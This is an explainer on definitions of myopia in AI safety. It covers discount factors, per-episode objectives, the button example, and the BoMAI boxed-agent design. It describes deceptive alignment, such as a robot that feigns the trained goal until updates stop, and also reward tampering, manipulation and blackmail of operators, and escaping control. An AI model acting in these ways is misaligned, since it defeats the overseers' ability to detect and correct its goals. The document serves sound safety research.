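# Definitions and varieties of myopia in AI systems

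## What is being called short-sighted

In AI safety research, "myopia" refers to several ways in which an AI system can be short-sighted. Some writers mean a system that gives weight only to the very next reward, and some mean one that gives weight to everything up to a cut-off and nothing beyond it. Others mean a system that tries to give a good answer without regard to the answer's effects on the world, or one whose reasoning leaves out certain consequences. Researchers are interested in myopia because many of the failures they fear most in advanced AI require patience, which a short-sighted system would lack. The senses of the word agree in simple cases but differ in harder ones, so a safety argument that works for one sense can fail for another.

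### Agents, rewards and training

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a score. At each step the learner, called the *agent*, observes its situation and acts. Its surroundings, the *environment*, then produce a new situation and a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. In modern systems the policy is a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters.

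Actions can pay off late. A chess move may win the game thirty moves on, and a learner that looked only at the immediate score would never find it. The usual target is therefore the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards scaled down:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the action under consideration, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step late counts as 9. With γ at 1 it counts in full. With γ at 0 it counts for nothing, and so does everything else after R₁. (Some authors write "discount rate" for the same number. This invites confusion with economics, where a rate of zero means no discounting at all.)

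Many tasks also break into *episodes*, such as a game, a trip through a maze, or a conversation. Training adds up the rewards for each episode separately, and in the textbook picture each episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Real systems do not always fit that picture, and where an episode properly ends is disputed.

Learning usually happens by gradient descent. After some experience, an algorithm works out which small change to each parameter would have improved the score, makes those changes, and repeats this a very large number of times. This produces a policy that scores well, but nothing in the procedure writes the reward into the policy as its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which gave the field much of its language for this gap between the reward and the policy's goal, illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their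 genes, but humans care about food, resources, community and mating, which went together with spreading genes in the ancestral environment.

### Patience as the danger

If a trained system can have a goal that differs from the reward, it can also have a reason to hide that difference. *Deceptive alignment* is when a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. The same paper gives a toy example in which a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The robot knows that its training favours corner A, top left, but its own goal is corner B, top right. It also knows that it will run the task five times, that only the first two runs are training, and that if it makes a wrong move in either of them, the training process will rewrite its goal to A.

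Suppose the robot wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B in the first run, it will go to A in every later run, so it reaches B only once. If it instead goes to A twice and waits until the updates have stopped, it can go to B in the remaining three runs. So the robot passes up B at first to reach it more often later, and during training nobody can tell it from a robot that really wants A.

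Now suppose the system wants to reach B only in the current run, so it places no value on three later visits. It heads for B at the first opportunity, and the training process catches it. Its goal was just as wrong as before, but the problem showed while someone could still correct it. The safety case for myopia is that it removes a motive for concealing a bad goal, even though it does not supply a good one.

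*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives three more general conditions for deceptive alignment. The system must have an objective that extends across parameter updates. It must be able to model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. And it must expect the threat of modification to go away eventually. A short-sighted system fails the first condition, and a system that fails it "will just always defect", meaning that it will openly pursue its own goal. A footnote adds that the first condition can be replaced by anything else that makes defecting later more valuable to the system than defecting now. The paper leaves open when training would produce objectives that extend across updates. Its best guess is that this happens when the task demands them, for instance because actions have permanent consequences across episodes.

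Strategies other than deception can also require an agent to care about the future. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger consider an agent whose task is to imitate a human. A far-sighted imitator might do a poor job now to make its later job easier, for example by giving the human a simple plan, because a human following one is easy to imitate. An imitator that cares only about the present step has no reason to do this. Xu and Hubinger add that myopia does not make an agent more competent. A myopic imitator that watches someone buy paperclips and misunderstands what humans want can still do enormous harm.

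### Signal, goal and reasoning

A system described as myopic may be short-sighted in its training signal, in the goal it ends up with after training, or in the way it reasons, and the term alone doesn't specify which.

A training signal is short-sighted when it gives an action no credit for rewards that come later. Anyone with access to the training code can check this, but the goal the system learns is harder to determine. Suppose a firm trains a trading system and scores it each evening on the day's profit. The system might come to pursue only the current day's profit, or it might just as easily come to pursue profit whenever it comes. The two goals would lead to the same trades on most days, so the evening scores would be nearly the same for both.

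Xu and Hubinger distinguish *reward*, which the training environment gives to the agent, from *utility*, which the agent is internally trying to maximize. The trading system's reward stops at the closing bell, but inspecting the reward will not reveal whether its utility stops there too.

Reasoning can differ from both in how far-sighted it is. An investor with a far-sighted goal, decades away, may never consider that her own trades move prices. A forecaster with a short-sighted goal, who cares only about the accuracy of today's forecast, may still work out that publishing it will push the market towards the published figure.

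Xu and Hubinger call the inner property *myopic cognition* and distinguish it from *myopic training*. They write that such training might produce myopic cognition but is not sufficient for it, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows precisely what myopic cognition is. Their term covers both goal and reasoning. It is more helpful to use it only for reasoning that does not take certain consequences into account, whatever the training signal was. Under this definition, the investor has slightly myopic cognition and the forecaster does not.

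The distinction matters for current proposals as well as older ones. *MONA* (2025), a training method from Google DeepMind, combines short-sighted optimization with far-sighted reward. It aims to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward in ways their developers do not want and may not detect. Here the training is short-sighted. It removes the reward for such plans, but a trained system might still follow one for reasons of its own. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also uses myopic optimization as a component, in a method for building agents that accept correction. The method lets an agent reject updates to itself without penalty, so that its original goal gives it no reason to avoid them by other means. The agent then optimizes myopically for the value it predicts it would get if it rejected the updates, but it actually accepts them.

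### The button

Xu and Hubinger describe a small environment that illustrates many of these differences. In each episode, an agent can press a button or not. Pressing gives +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next, so an episode's reward depends on both the current choice and the previous one.

| | Presses now | Refrains now |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed in the previous episode | −9 | −10 |
| Refrained in the previous episode | +1 | 0 |

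In every row, pressing earns the agent 1 more in the current episode than not pressing. But an agent that always presses does much worse over several episodes than one that never does. It gets +1 in its first episode and −9 in each later one, for a total of −35 after five episodes, while the agent that never presses gets 0 in every episode.

The example seems odd at first because the imprudent agent is the one that is supposed to pass. Refraining is the prudent choice, and the paper compares the set-up to the marshmallow test, in which a child who leaves one sweet alone earns a second. But a deceptive system needs this same kind of prudence. An agent that refrains is trading reward now for more reward later, as the robot did when it went to corner A. The goal is therefore to build an agent that reliably presses, even though it loses 9 an episode by doing so.

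To keep the example simple, Xu and Hubinger assume that the agent's utility equals its reward. Even so, the agent's behaviour is ambiguous. An agent that presses may know that this affects the next episode and not care, or it may never have discovered the connection. Only the first agent has the desired property. Conversely, they give several reasons why an agent that does not care about the next episode might still refuse to press.

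A reader of the post asked whether "episode" was the right word, since it seemed very strange for an action to change the reward of a later episode, and it was not obvious that the agents in two episodes were even the same agent. The reply was that the word was correct and the strangeness intended. So long as episodes are independent, an agent that cares about future episodes acts the same as one that does not, because neither can affect them. The button deliberately makes a later episode's reward depend on an earlier action, so that a hidden concern for future episodes can show in the agent's behavior. The button cannot distinguish an agent that cares only about its next reward from one that cares about the whole current episode, because each episode contains a single decision and both agents press.

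### Where the word came from

Reinforcement-learning researchers used the word "myopia" before safety researchers did. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone call an agent myopic if it heavily discounts future reward. Myopia in this sense is a matter of degree and a property of the agent's discount factor.

In AI safety, the term "myopia" seems to start with Evan Hubinger's August 2019 forum post, *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*. Hubinger wanted a property that an overseer could verify by inspecting a model's internal workings, because verifying its behaviour would mean testing every input. He described a myopic agent as one that "only considers how best to answer the single question" in front of it, with no thought for long-term consequences. This early definition leaves unclear whether the limit is on the agent's reasoning, as "considers"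 implies, or on its goal, as "how best to answer the single question" suggests.

He also suggested implementing this with a *stop-gradient*, a deep learning instruction that lets a number pass forward through a calculation but keeps training from adjusting whatever produced it. Hubinger applied the idea to the agent's own planning, an analogy he credits to Scott Garrabrant. The agent would have a model of the world but would not optimize through certain parts of it. He argued that such one-way restrictions might be fairly common. For example, an agent that wants an accurate picture of the world changes only the picture to make the two match.

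He argued that myopia could not guarantee safety by itself but should at least prevent deceptive alignment, since a myopic agent has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, commented that a system with a short horizon could still do great damage within it. A system that looked one second ahead would use up everything on Earth in the first half of that second if doing so served its goal in the second half, so it is unclear how short a horizon would be short enough. Another commenter thought that myopia was a poor fit for the problem and would reduce capability too much, and that it would be better to penalize a system for becoming more able to achieve its objective. Hubinger answered that the loss of capability depends on the task. Suppose a model is being trained to imitate a human who can consult the model. If it looks ahead,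 it may output a blank string, because a human who gets no help is easier to predict. A properly myopic model would match the human as closely as it could, which would make it more capable.

That October, Demski (2019) took up the idea in the series *Partial Agency*, treating it as a clue to something wider. The opening post, also called *Partial Agency*, gives three names for what he suspected was one phenomenon: Hubinger's "myopia", Garrabrant's "stop-gradients" and his own "directionality". A later post, "Defining Myopia", contains formal definitions, but one reader complained that it never gave the succinct description of myopia it seemed meant to open with, and that it left them more confused than when they started. Demski replied about five months later that he had been using "myopia" as a "focusing object" and was inclined to think any definition too hasty, including his own. He said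 he had first tried the term "partial agency" so that nobody would think he meant one of the better-defined versions.

Several better-defined versions are now in circulation:

| Sense | What it means | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | Choosing each action only for the reward that this action receives; a discount factor of zero | Goal |
| Per-episode objective | Caring about all reward within the current episode and nothing after it | Goal |
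| Output-only objective | Scoring the output itself, by a standard that does not run through the output's consequences | Goal |
| Indifference to future inputs | Having no incentive to change which questions, users or data one will meet later | Signal or goal |
| Myopic training | Giving an action no credit for later reward | Signal |
| Myopic cognition | Reasoning that does not take certain consequences into account | Reasoning |

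## Valuing only near rewards

Absolute myopia is the simplest of these senses to write down. Demski did so in the 2019 series *Partial Agency*, in a notation that also covers milder kinds of short-sightedness. Number an agent's decisions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and number the rewards the same way, so that reward n arrives right after decision n. Then fₙ(i) stands for how much decision n values reward i. At decision n the agent picks whatever gives it the highest expected total of

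fₙ(n)Rₙ + fₙ(n+1)Rₙ₊₁ + fₙ(n+2)Rₙ₊₂ + …

Earlier rewards are left out because the agent can no longer change them. Demski calls the whole collection of weights a *generalized objective*. An ordinary objective gives a reward the same value for every decision, while a generalized objective can use different weights for each decision. The agent may therefore value Friday's reward differently when deciding on Monday than when deciding on Tuesday.

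| | Weight of reward i at decision n (for i ≥ n) | Weights of rewards 5, 6, 7 and 8 at decision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Exponential discounting, with γ = 0.9 | γⁱ⁻ⁿ | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |
| Hard horizon of H steps, with H = 3 | 1 if i < n + H, otherwise 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |

Exponential discounting is the usual return, written separately for each decision. A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead has roughly a hard horizon. Absolute myopia is the limiting case of both, since γ = 0 and H = 1 give the same weights.

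These weights restrict what the agent values, but not what it remembers or how well it thinks. Demski's example is a system that predicts a sequence one item at a time. It can use everything it has seen so far and still aim only to get the next item right. Demski thinks such a short-sighted objective may be the correct one if the purpose is to get predictions without manipulation.

### Nearly zero is not zero

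Knox and Stone call an agent myopic if it discounts heavily. Whether a discount factor of 0.05 is almost as good as 0, as this usage suggests, depends on the stakes.

If the penalty for pressing Xu and Hubinger's button comes one step later in the same stretch of interaction, the agent's discount factor, γ, applies to it. Pressing adds 1 to the current reward and takes 10 from the next one, so it is worth 1 − 10γ to the agent. The agent presses if γ is below 0.1 and refrains if γ is above 0.1. At γ = 0.05, pressing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the agent presses. If the penalty is 100 instead, pressing is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the same agent refrains.

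A penalty of C deters every agent whose gamma is above 1/C. For any gamma above 0, some penalty is therefore large enough to deter the agent, but if gamma is exactly 0, pressing is worth 1 whatever the penalty. A test with a penalty of 10 cannot distinguish a gamma of 0.05 from a gamma of 0, so an agent that passed it might still behave patiently once it had enough to gain. This is a concern for deceptive alignment, where the reward for waiting could be far larger than any available in a test.

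*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions an intuitive interpretation of the discount factor γ, in which the agent has a probability of 1 − γ of dying at each step and doesn't care what happens after its death. If γ is 0.05, the agent has a one in twenty chance of surviving to the next step, so it still has reason to prepare for that step if enough depends on it. If γ is 0, the agent is certain to die before the next step and has no reason to prepare.

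A longer delay, by contrast, gives an agent less reason to refrain. If the cost comes two steps later, an agent with a gamma of 0.05 refrains only when the cost exceeds 400, and at three steps the cost must exceed 8,000. Even a patient agent, with a gamma of 0.99, will press the original button if the cost of 10 is 230 steps away. A discount factor between 0 and 1 therefore determines how large a cost must be at a given delay to stop the agent, and the same agent can count as short-sighted or far-sighted depending on the task.

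*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) bases its definition of myopic discount factors on a comparison of this kind. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it remains the best for every discount factor close enough to 1. Roughly, a discount factor is myopic if it leads the agent away from such policies. In the button example, the Blackwell optimal policy is to refrain from pressing, so a gamma of 0.05 is myopic when the cost is 10 but not when it is 100.

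If rewards are capped, a small discount factor is enough to rule out large sacrifices of present reward, and γ doesn't need to be exactly 0. Lattimore and Hutter assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. All rewards after the current one are then together worth at most γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ), or about 0.053 when γ is 0.05. Such an agent will never give up more than 0.053 of present reward for future rewards. But small sacrifices remain possible. If two answers would earn 0.90 and 0.91 now, future rewards can still determine which one the agent chooses, and a deceptive system may need no more freedom than that. The cap must also apply to what the agent itself values, which could be unlimited even if the training reward is not.

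With a gamma of 0, an absolutely myopic agent has no incentive to choose one action over another when both earn exactly the same reward now, even if one of them ruins the next step. Lattimore and Hutter's agents settle such ties by an arbitrary rule.

An agent with a hard horizon counts rewards and penalties in full up to the cut-off and ignores any beyond it, however large. With H = 1, the agent always presses the button. With H = 2, it includes the penalty, so pressing is worth −9 and it refrains. If the penalty came one step later, the H = 2 agent would press the button, even if the penalty were a million. A designer relying on a hard horizon would therefore have to know in advance how soon the dangerous consequences could arrive.

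The ambiguity of "discount rate" matters most at zero. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes agents as having "a time discount rate of zero", meaning a gamma of 0. *Being serious about non-commitment* uses the economists' formula e^(−ρt) for decision-makers who cannot bind their future selves. In that formula the discount rate is ρ, so a rate of zero means no discounting, and a gamma of 0 would require an infinite rate.

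### Plans that the agent later abandons

Demski wanted to define myopia in general, as well as the special case of absolute myopia. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if it still wants to carry out its earlier plans when the time comes. He suggests calling a generalized objective myopic when it is not dynamically consistent, meaning that fₙ(i) cannot be written as a function of i alone. If the same weights f(i) applied to every decision, the agent would value each later reward the same on Monday and Tuesday, so on Tuesday it would still want to carry out Monday's plan.

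When an agent's horizon moves forward with time, its later preferences can disagree with its earlier ones. Suppose an agent will choose at step 2 between option A, which gives a reward of 1 at step 2, and option B, which gives a reward of 3 at step 3. The agent has a hard horizon of two steps, so it counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1, it prefers A, because it values A at 1 and B at 0, since B's reward is beyond its horizon. At step 2, its horizon covers steps 2 and 3, so it values A at 1 and B at 3 and prefers B.

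At step 1 the agent can foresee this, and it would pay to prevent it. Left free, it will choose B, which is worth nothing from where it stands. If it could bind itself to A it would get 1, so it should accept any price below 1. By paying 0.5, say, it ends up with a total of 0.5 when it could have had 3. Other agents facing the same choice have no reason to bind themselves:

| Agent | Values of A and B at step 1 | Values of A and B at step 2 | Pays to bind itself? |
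|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, H = 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 3 | Yes, up to 1 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 1 and 1.5 | No, it wants B throughout |
| γ = 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.0075 | 1 and 0.15 | No, it wants A throughout |
| γ = 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | No, at step 1 it is indifferent |

Exponential discounters keep to their plans, but as the formula stands they fail Demski's test, because the weight on a reward depends on which decision is being made. Reward 3, for example, has a weight of γ² at decision 1 and γ at decision 2. Multiplying all of one decision's weights by the same positive number changes none of its choices, and multiplying decision n's weights by γⁿ gives every decision the same weights, f(i) = γⁱ. Demski's definition therefore needs to allow for rescaling. Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this result, in which an agent is consistent in every environment if and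 only if each decision's weights on the rewards still to come are a rescaled copy of the first decision's weights on those rewards.

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) explains that under exponential discounting, the relative importance of two future rewards does not change as the agent approaches them. If a reward's weight depends only on its delay, no other rule has this property, because the comparison stays fixed only when each weight is the same fraction of the one before it. Lattimore and Hutter credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. It doesn't follow that rational agents must discount exponentially. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* points out that Paul Samuelson, who introduced the formula, called its assumptions arbitrary, and that economists adopted it because it was easy to work with.

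Absolute myopia fits the proposal awkwardly. Decision 1 gives reward 2 a weight of 0, decision 2 gives it a weight of 1, and no rescaling will turn 0 into 1. An agent with a gamma of 0 is therefore inconsistent by Demski's test and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, whereas an agent with a gamma of 0.0001 passes both. But the inconsistency is unusual, because at step 1 the absolutely myopic agent is indifferent to what it does at step 2. Any plan it makes for step 2 comes from arbitrary tie-breaking, so it loses nothing by its step 1 preferences if it later does something else, and it would not give up any reward to control that later choice.

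Demski's test also separates agents in ways that have little to do with how far ahead they look. An agent with what Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime cares about all rewards up to a fixed date and none after it. They show that this agent is consistent, because the cut-off stays where it is as time passes, so it is not myopic by the test, even on its last day. An agent that discounts hyperbolically is inconsistent, and so myopic by the test, even though it can value distant rewards far more than a consistent agent does. Its weights are 1/(1 + κ(i − n)), where κ sets how steeply they fall. With κ = 1, a reward 99 steps away keeps a hundredth of its value, compared with about 0.00003 for a consistent agent with a gamma of 0.9. Economists use the hyperbolic formula to describe people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would rather have $100 at once than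 wait another day for $110.

Inconsistency can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent may take a prize at any step and end the game, and the prize grows the longer it waits: 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. With a moving horizon of two steps, the agent decides at step 1 to wait and take 2/3 at step 2. At step 2 it can see the 3/4, so it waits again, and it continues this way without ever taking a prize. An exponential discounter with a gamma of 0.9 plans at the outset to wait two steps for the 3/4 and follows that plan. Lattimore and Hutter note that moving horizons are common in game-playing programs and seldom cause serious trouble there, presumably because few games have rewards like these. They also show that agents whose weights are nearly consistent lose little from the inconsistency.

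An agent that understands its own inconsistency can do better by treating its later decisions as if other players would make them. Suppose it expects to pass up the prize at step 3. Then it has nothing to wait for at step 2, so it takes the 2/3 there. Because it knows this in advance, it can safely wait at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter find exactly two stable patterns for this agent, taking the prize at even steps or at odd steps. The two patterns yield different rewards, and stability alone does not determine which one the agent will follow.

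An agent's willingness to bind its later self helps show whether its goals or its forecasts are short-sighted. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, consider people who are patient but forecast the future poorly. Their preferences also reverse, but they don't want to commit themselves in advance, because their later selves will want the same things and see the outcome more clearly. Since poor forecasting can also cause a reversal, a reversal doesn't show by itself that an agent's goal is short-sighted. A willingness to give something up for commitment is better evidence of a conflict between goals.

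This inconsistency is also a reason to be wary of relying on a moving horizon for safety. Demski observes that systems will often have an incentive to modify themselves to become more consistent. An agent with a two-step horizon would give up some current reward to control its later decisions, so if it can rewrite itself, the horizon its designers chose may not last. An absolutely myopic agent, whose horizon is one step, would not give up any current reward to make such a change.

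### Refusing improvements

Demski offers an alternative definition that does not use weights. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If each decision is treated as a party with its own interests, an agent is myopic when it refuses certain Pareto improvements. The agent that waits forever for a bigger prize refuses such an improvement. If it had taken the 2/3 at step 2, decisions 1 and 2 would both have been better off, since reward 2 falls within both their horizons, and every other decision would have got nothing either way.

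This definition is connected to the earlier one. Demski argues that an agent that takes every Pareto improvement must behave as though it had a single set of weights f(i). If the agent could coordinate its separate decisions, it would take these improvements and would no longer be myopic. He concludes that a myopic agent must fail to coordinate with itself. No choice of weights can guarantee this failure, because it depends on how the agent reasons about its other decisions.

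Pressing the button does not count as such a refusal. Never pressing would be better than always pressing for every decision except the first, which would lose its +1, and the later decisions cannot make up that loss. Always pressing also fits a single set of weights, those of any exponential discounter with a gamma between 0 and 0.1. So under the Pareto definition, the behaviour that Xu and Hubinger want from a myopic agent is not evidence that it is myopic.

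In other cases the definition is too broad. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a small sum in an open one. The predictor knows about as much about the agent's behaviour as the agent does. Suppose an exponential discounter meets this problem repeatedly, at long intervals. Each time, it wants to take both boxes, but it would gladly commit to taking only the closed one in future cases. Its behaviour is inconsistent even though it weights rewards consistently. *Myopia Mythology* describes a scale of this sort. At the far-sighted extreme are agents that cooperate so thoroughly that they merge into a collective. Agents that cooperate in repeated dealings but betray a partner they will meet only once rank as slightly more myopic, even though they may be planning to seize resources on the scale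 of a galaxy.

Demski was not satisfied with the Pareto definition because it defines a myopic agent "in the negative", specifying which gains the agent passes up but not what it is trying to do. Generalized objectives do specify what the agent is trying to do, but they cannot rule out an agent that chooses strategically among self-fulfilling predictions. Hubinger commented on the proposal that, for his purposes, he wanted something closer to absolute myopia than to a condition about dynamic consistency, and that he thought even absolute myopia was not enough to prevent deceptive alignment.

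## Maximizing reward within one episode

An absolutely myopic agent has no reason of its own to do the first step of a task well so that the last step succeeds. A per-episode objective loosens this restriction by having the agent count all the reward it expects in the current episode, at full value, and ignore any reward after it. In Demski's notation, fₙ(i) is 1 if reward i falls in the same episode as decision n, and 0 otherwise.

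The cut-off is fixed within an episode, as it is for an agent with a fixed lifetime, so the agent never has a reason to abandon a plan partway through the episode. Suppose each episode has three steps. A new episode begins at step 4, and the rewards from steps 4, 5 and 6 all start to count at once. At step 3 the agent gave those rewards no weight, so it would have given up no reward to control what it does at step 4. The objective is absolute myopia applied to whole episodes instead of single steps.

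How much this protects anyone depends on what the agent can reach before the episode ends, and on where the end is.

### The boxed agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) give an unusually exact version of this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They worry that if a capable enough agent maximizes reward over its whole future, its best plan may be to seize control of whatever hands out the reward and stop people from taking it back. Their alternative is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical design. It is precise enough to prove things about, but nobody could run it because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many other possible worlds.

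BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. A time limit stops an episode from lasting forever. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

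The agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of rewards in the current episode, with no discounting. It cannot affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are settled, so it gains nothing by changing the outside world in one way rather than another. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *unambitious*, though it may still have an incentive to influence the operator or the room.

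Neither the room nor the objective would be enough alone:

| | Sealed room | Open room |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only this episode's reward | Outside influence arrives too late to pay | The agent can act outside and collect the proceeds before the episode ends |
| Counts all future reward | The agent can persuade the operator to do something outside that pays in a later episode | Nothing limits what is worth seizing |

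In the top right cell, an agent with internet access might send a message at step 10 that persuades a technician to set its rewards to the maximum from step 20 onward. The agent would then have taken over its own reward even though it cares about nothing beyond the episode. In the bottom left cell, the agent might persuade the operator to arrange a more generous replacement for next week. The room does not prevent this, because one episode can affect the next through what the operator does in between.

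The room therefore has to be very well isolated. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete shell with a cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises during an episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator, though they rate the job as much safer than coal mining. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and note that a person stops only about one every few years. They argue that this design would cap the information that leaves during an episode at a chosen number of bits, given three assumptions about physics and about what a person in a glass box can do.

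### What counts as this episode's reward

The argument so far assumes that the agent has true beliefs about its situation, but BoMAI has to learn about its situation. It begins with an enormous collection of *world models*, which are programs that predict the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. It gives each model a starting probability and revises it as evidence comes in. At the start of each episode, it picks the most probable world model and makes the plan that would earn the most reward if that model were true.

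In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and BoMAI learns from the results. The probability that the mentor acts in an episode is proportional to BoMAI's expected information gain, up to a maximum of 1.

A problem remains even when the agent predicts perfectly. The operator types a reward, and the computer stores it in memory. One world model treats the typed number as the reward, and another treats the stored number as the reward. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models make the same predictions, so ordinary experience can't show which is right. But they lead to different plans. An agent that believes the second model might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the memory cell, and it would still be maximizing the current episode's reward as it understands it.

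A per-episode objective limits which rewards count, but not when their causes can occur. To limit the causes too, Cohen and colleagues set the starting probabilities of the agent's world models so that it settles on the right one. Each model has one working memory that is unlimited but usable only between episodes, and another with a fixed number of cells, ℓ, which is all it can use during an episode. A model's starting probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.01, each extra cell divides the starting probability by 100, so a model that needs ten more cells than its rival starts out 10²⁰ times less probable, other things being equal.

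This penalty favours models that hold the outside world fixed during an episode. If the reward is the typed number, a model can wait until the episode ends to simulate outside events. If the reward depends on what the operator does after leaving, the model has to simulate those events before it can output the reward, which takes up limited memory. Cohen and colleagues call a world model *benign* if its rewards match something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the episode's actions. An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to influence the outside world.

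BoMAI plans with one model, which matters because an agent that averaged over all its models would usually leave some weight on the dangerous ones, and those could affect its plan if they predicted a large enough reward.

### What the theorems prove

Cohen and colleagues prove five theorems. The first four concern competence:

| Theorem | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The chance of calling in the mentor falls to zero |
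| 2 and 3 | The most probable model's predictions approach the truth, both for the mentor's behaviour and for the agent's own |
| 4 | The agent eventually earns at least as much per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin |
| 5 | The most probable model is eventually benign and stays so, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0 |

The first result holds because the agent starts with finite uncertainty. The information it expects to gain in an episode is at least proportional to the square of the chance of calling in the mentor, so the sum of those squares over all episodes must be finite.

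All of this assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include the true world and the mentor's true way of acting. This assumption requires a very large collection of possibilities and makes the design impractical. The safety result, Theorem 5, also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer and that any model that is accurate enough but not benign uses more working memory during an episode than the true model does.

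The memory assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and the world around it should take more space than modelling the room alone, but the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard and, for each, took the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median. The networks tended to be larger for tasks with more variables, from a width of 20 for a task with two variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But another task with 24 variables needed a width of only 400, and none of the comparisons tested the assumption directly by setting an environment against a larger one that contained it. Cohen and colleagues present the exercise as a sign that the assumption can be tested and don't claim to have settled it.

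Theorem 5 also applies only after some number of episodes that nobody can compute in advance, and the probability gets close to 1 only when the memory penalty is severe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn very early that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) repeats the result and still makes only informal claims about this early period.

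An unambitious agent may still deceive its operator, because it has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can experiment with an agent that deceives them but isn't trying to take over. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it has no reason to call the harm off. They answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing. This works for threats the operator recognizes. But because the agent is indifferent to later damage, it could also give advice that earns a high reward in the room and does harm when somebody follows it a month later, which this defense doesn't cover.

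### Where an episode ends

BoMAI's episodes end when a button is pressed, but most AI systems have no such button. A language model may answer one message, hold a conversation for a week, or work on a project alongside many copies of itself. Each of these could count as an episode. The choice matters because a system that cares only about the current episode can do more within a long one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour in training to gain power later, notes that a model interested only in reward on the episode could still try to escape human control to get it, especially if the episode is long.

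Carlsmith distinguishes the *incentivized episode*, the span of time over which training actively pushes the model to optimize, from the *intuitive episode*, which is what people would normally call an episode, such as a game or a conversation. The two are often the same.

The episode that developers have in mind can differ from the incentivized episode. For example, the developers of a tutoring chatbot might treat each conversation as an episode and reset the chatbot afterwards, but score each conversation by the student's result in an exam a month later. Gradient descent then favours whatever the chatbot said that raised the result, so the incentivized episode lasts a month. Training will also push the chatbot to get the student to cheat if that raises the result, even though the cheating happens long after the conversation ends.

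The incentivized episode can also be shorter than the conversation. If the developers rate each reply separately and give it no credit for how later replies turn out, the incentivized episode is a single reply.

The incentivized episode describes the training signal, but the model's goal could extend beyond it. Training pushes the model to do well within the episode, and it discourages an interest in later events only when that interest reduces reward within the episode. Carlsmith similarly writes that when a model does not yet understand its own training, training will penalize longer-term goals whenever they lead the model to give up reward on the episode. Training would not discourage a tutor from also caring about the student's career as long as good exam results helped that career.

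*Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward with the current action, rather than as a period of time. An episode in this sense need not match a *transcript*, the record of one continuous run of the model.

In the first, ten copies of a model each write one part of a program in a separate transcript. The developers test the finished program and give all ten the same reward. In the second, a model writes some code and then reviews it for mistakes in the same transcript. The developers reward the code for passing its tests and the review for being accurate, and neither reward counts towards the other part.

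| | Intuitive episode | Incentivized episode | Actions that share reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten transcripts, one reward | Each transcript | From each action to the test of the whole program | All ten transcripts |
| One transcript, two separate rewards | The whole transcript | Each part, up to its own reward | Each part |

The two technical definitions mostly match each other and differ from the everyday one. In the first case, a copy that finishes early has a reason to leave clear notes for the others, since their success counts as its own. In the second, a model that maximizes only the current episode's reward gains nothing by hiding in the review that it cheated on the code, because the reward for the code belongs to an earlier episode and a truthful review earns more reward.

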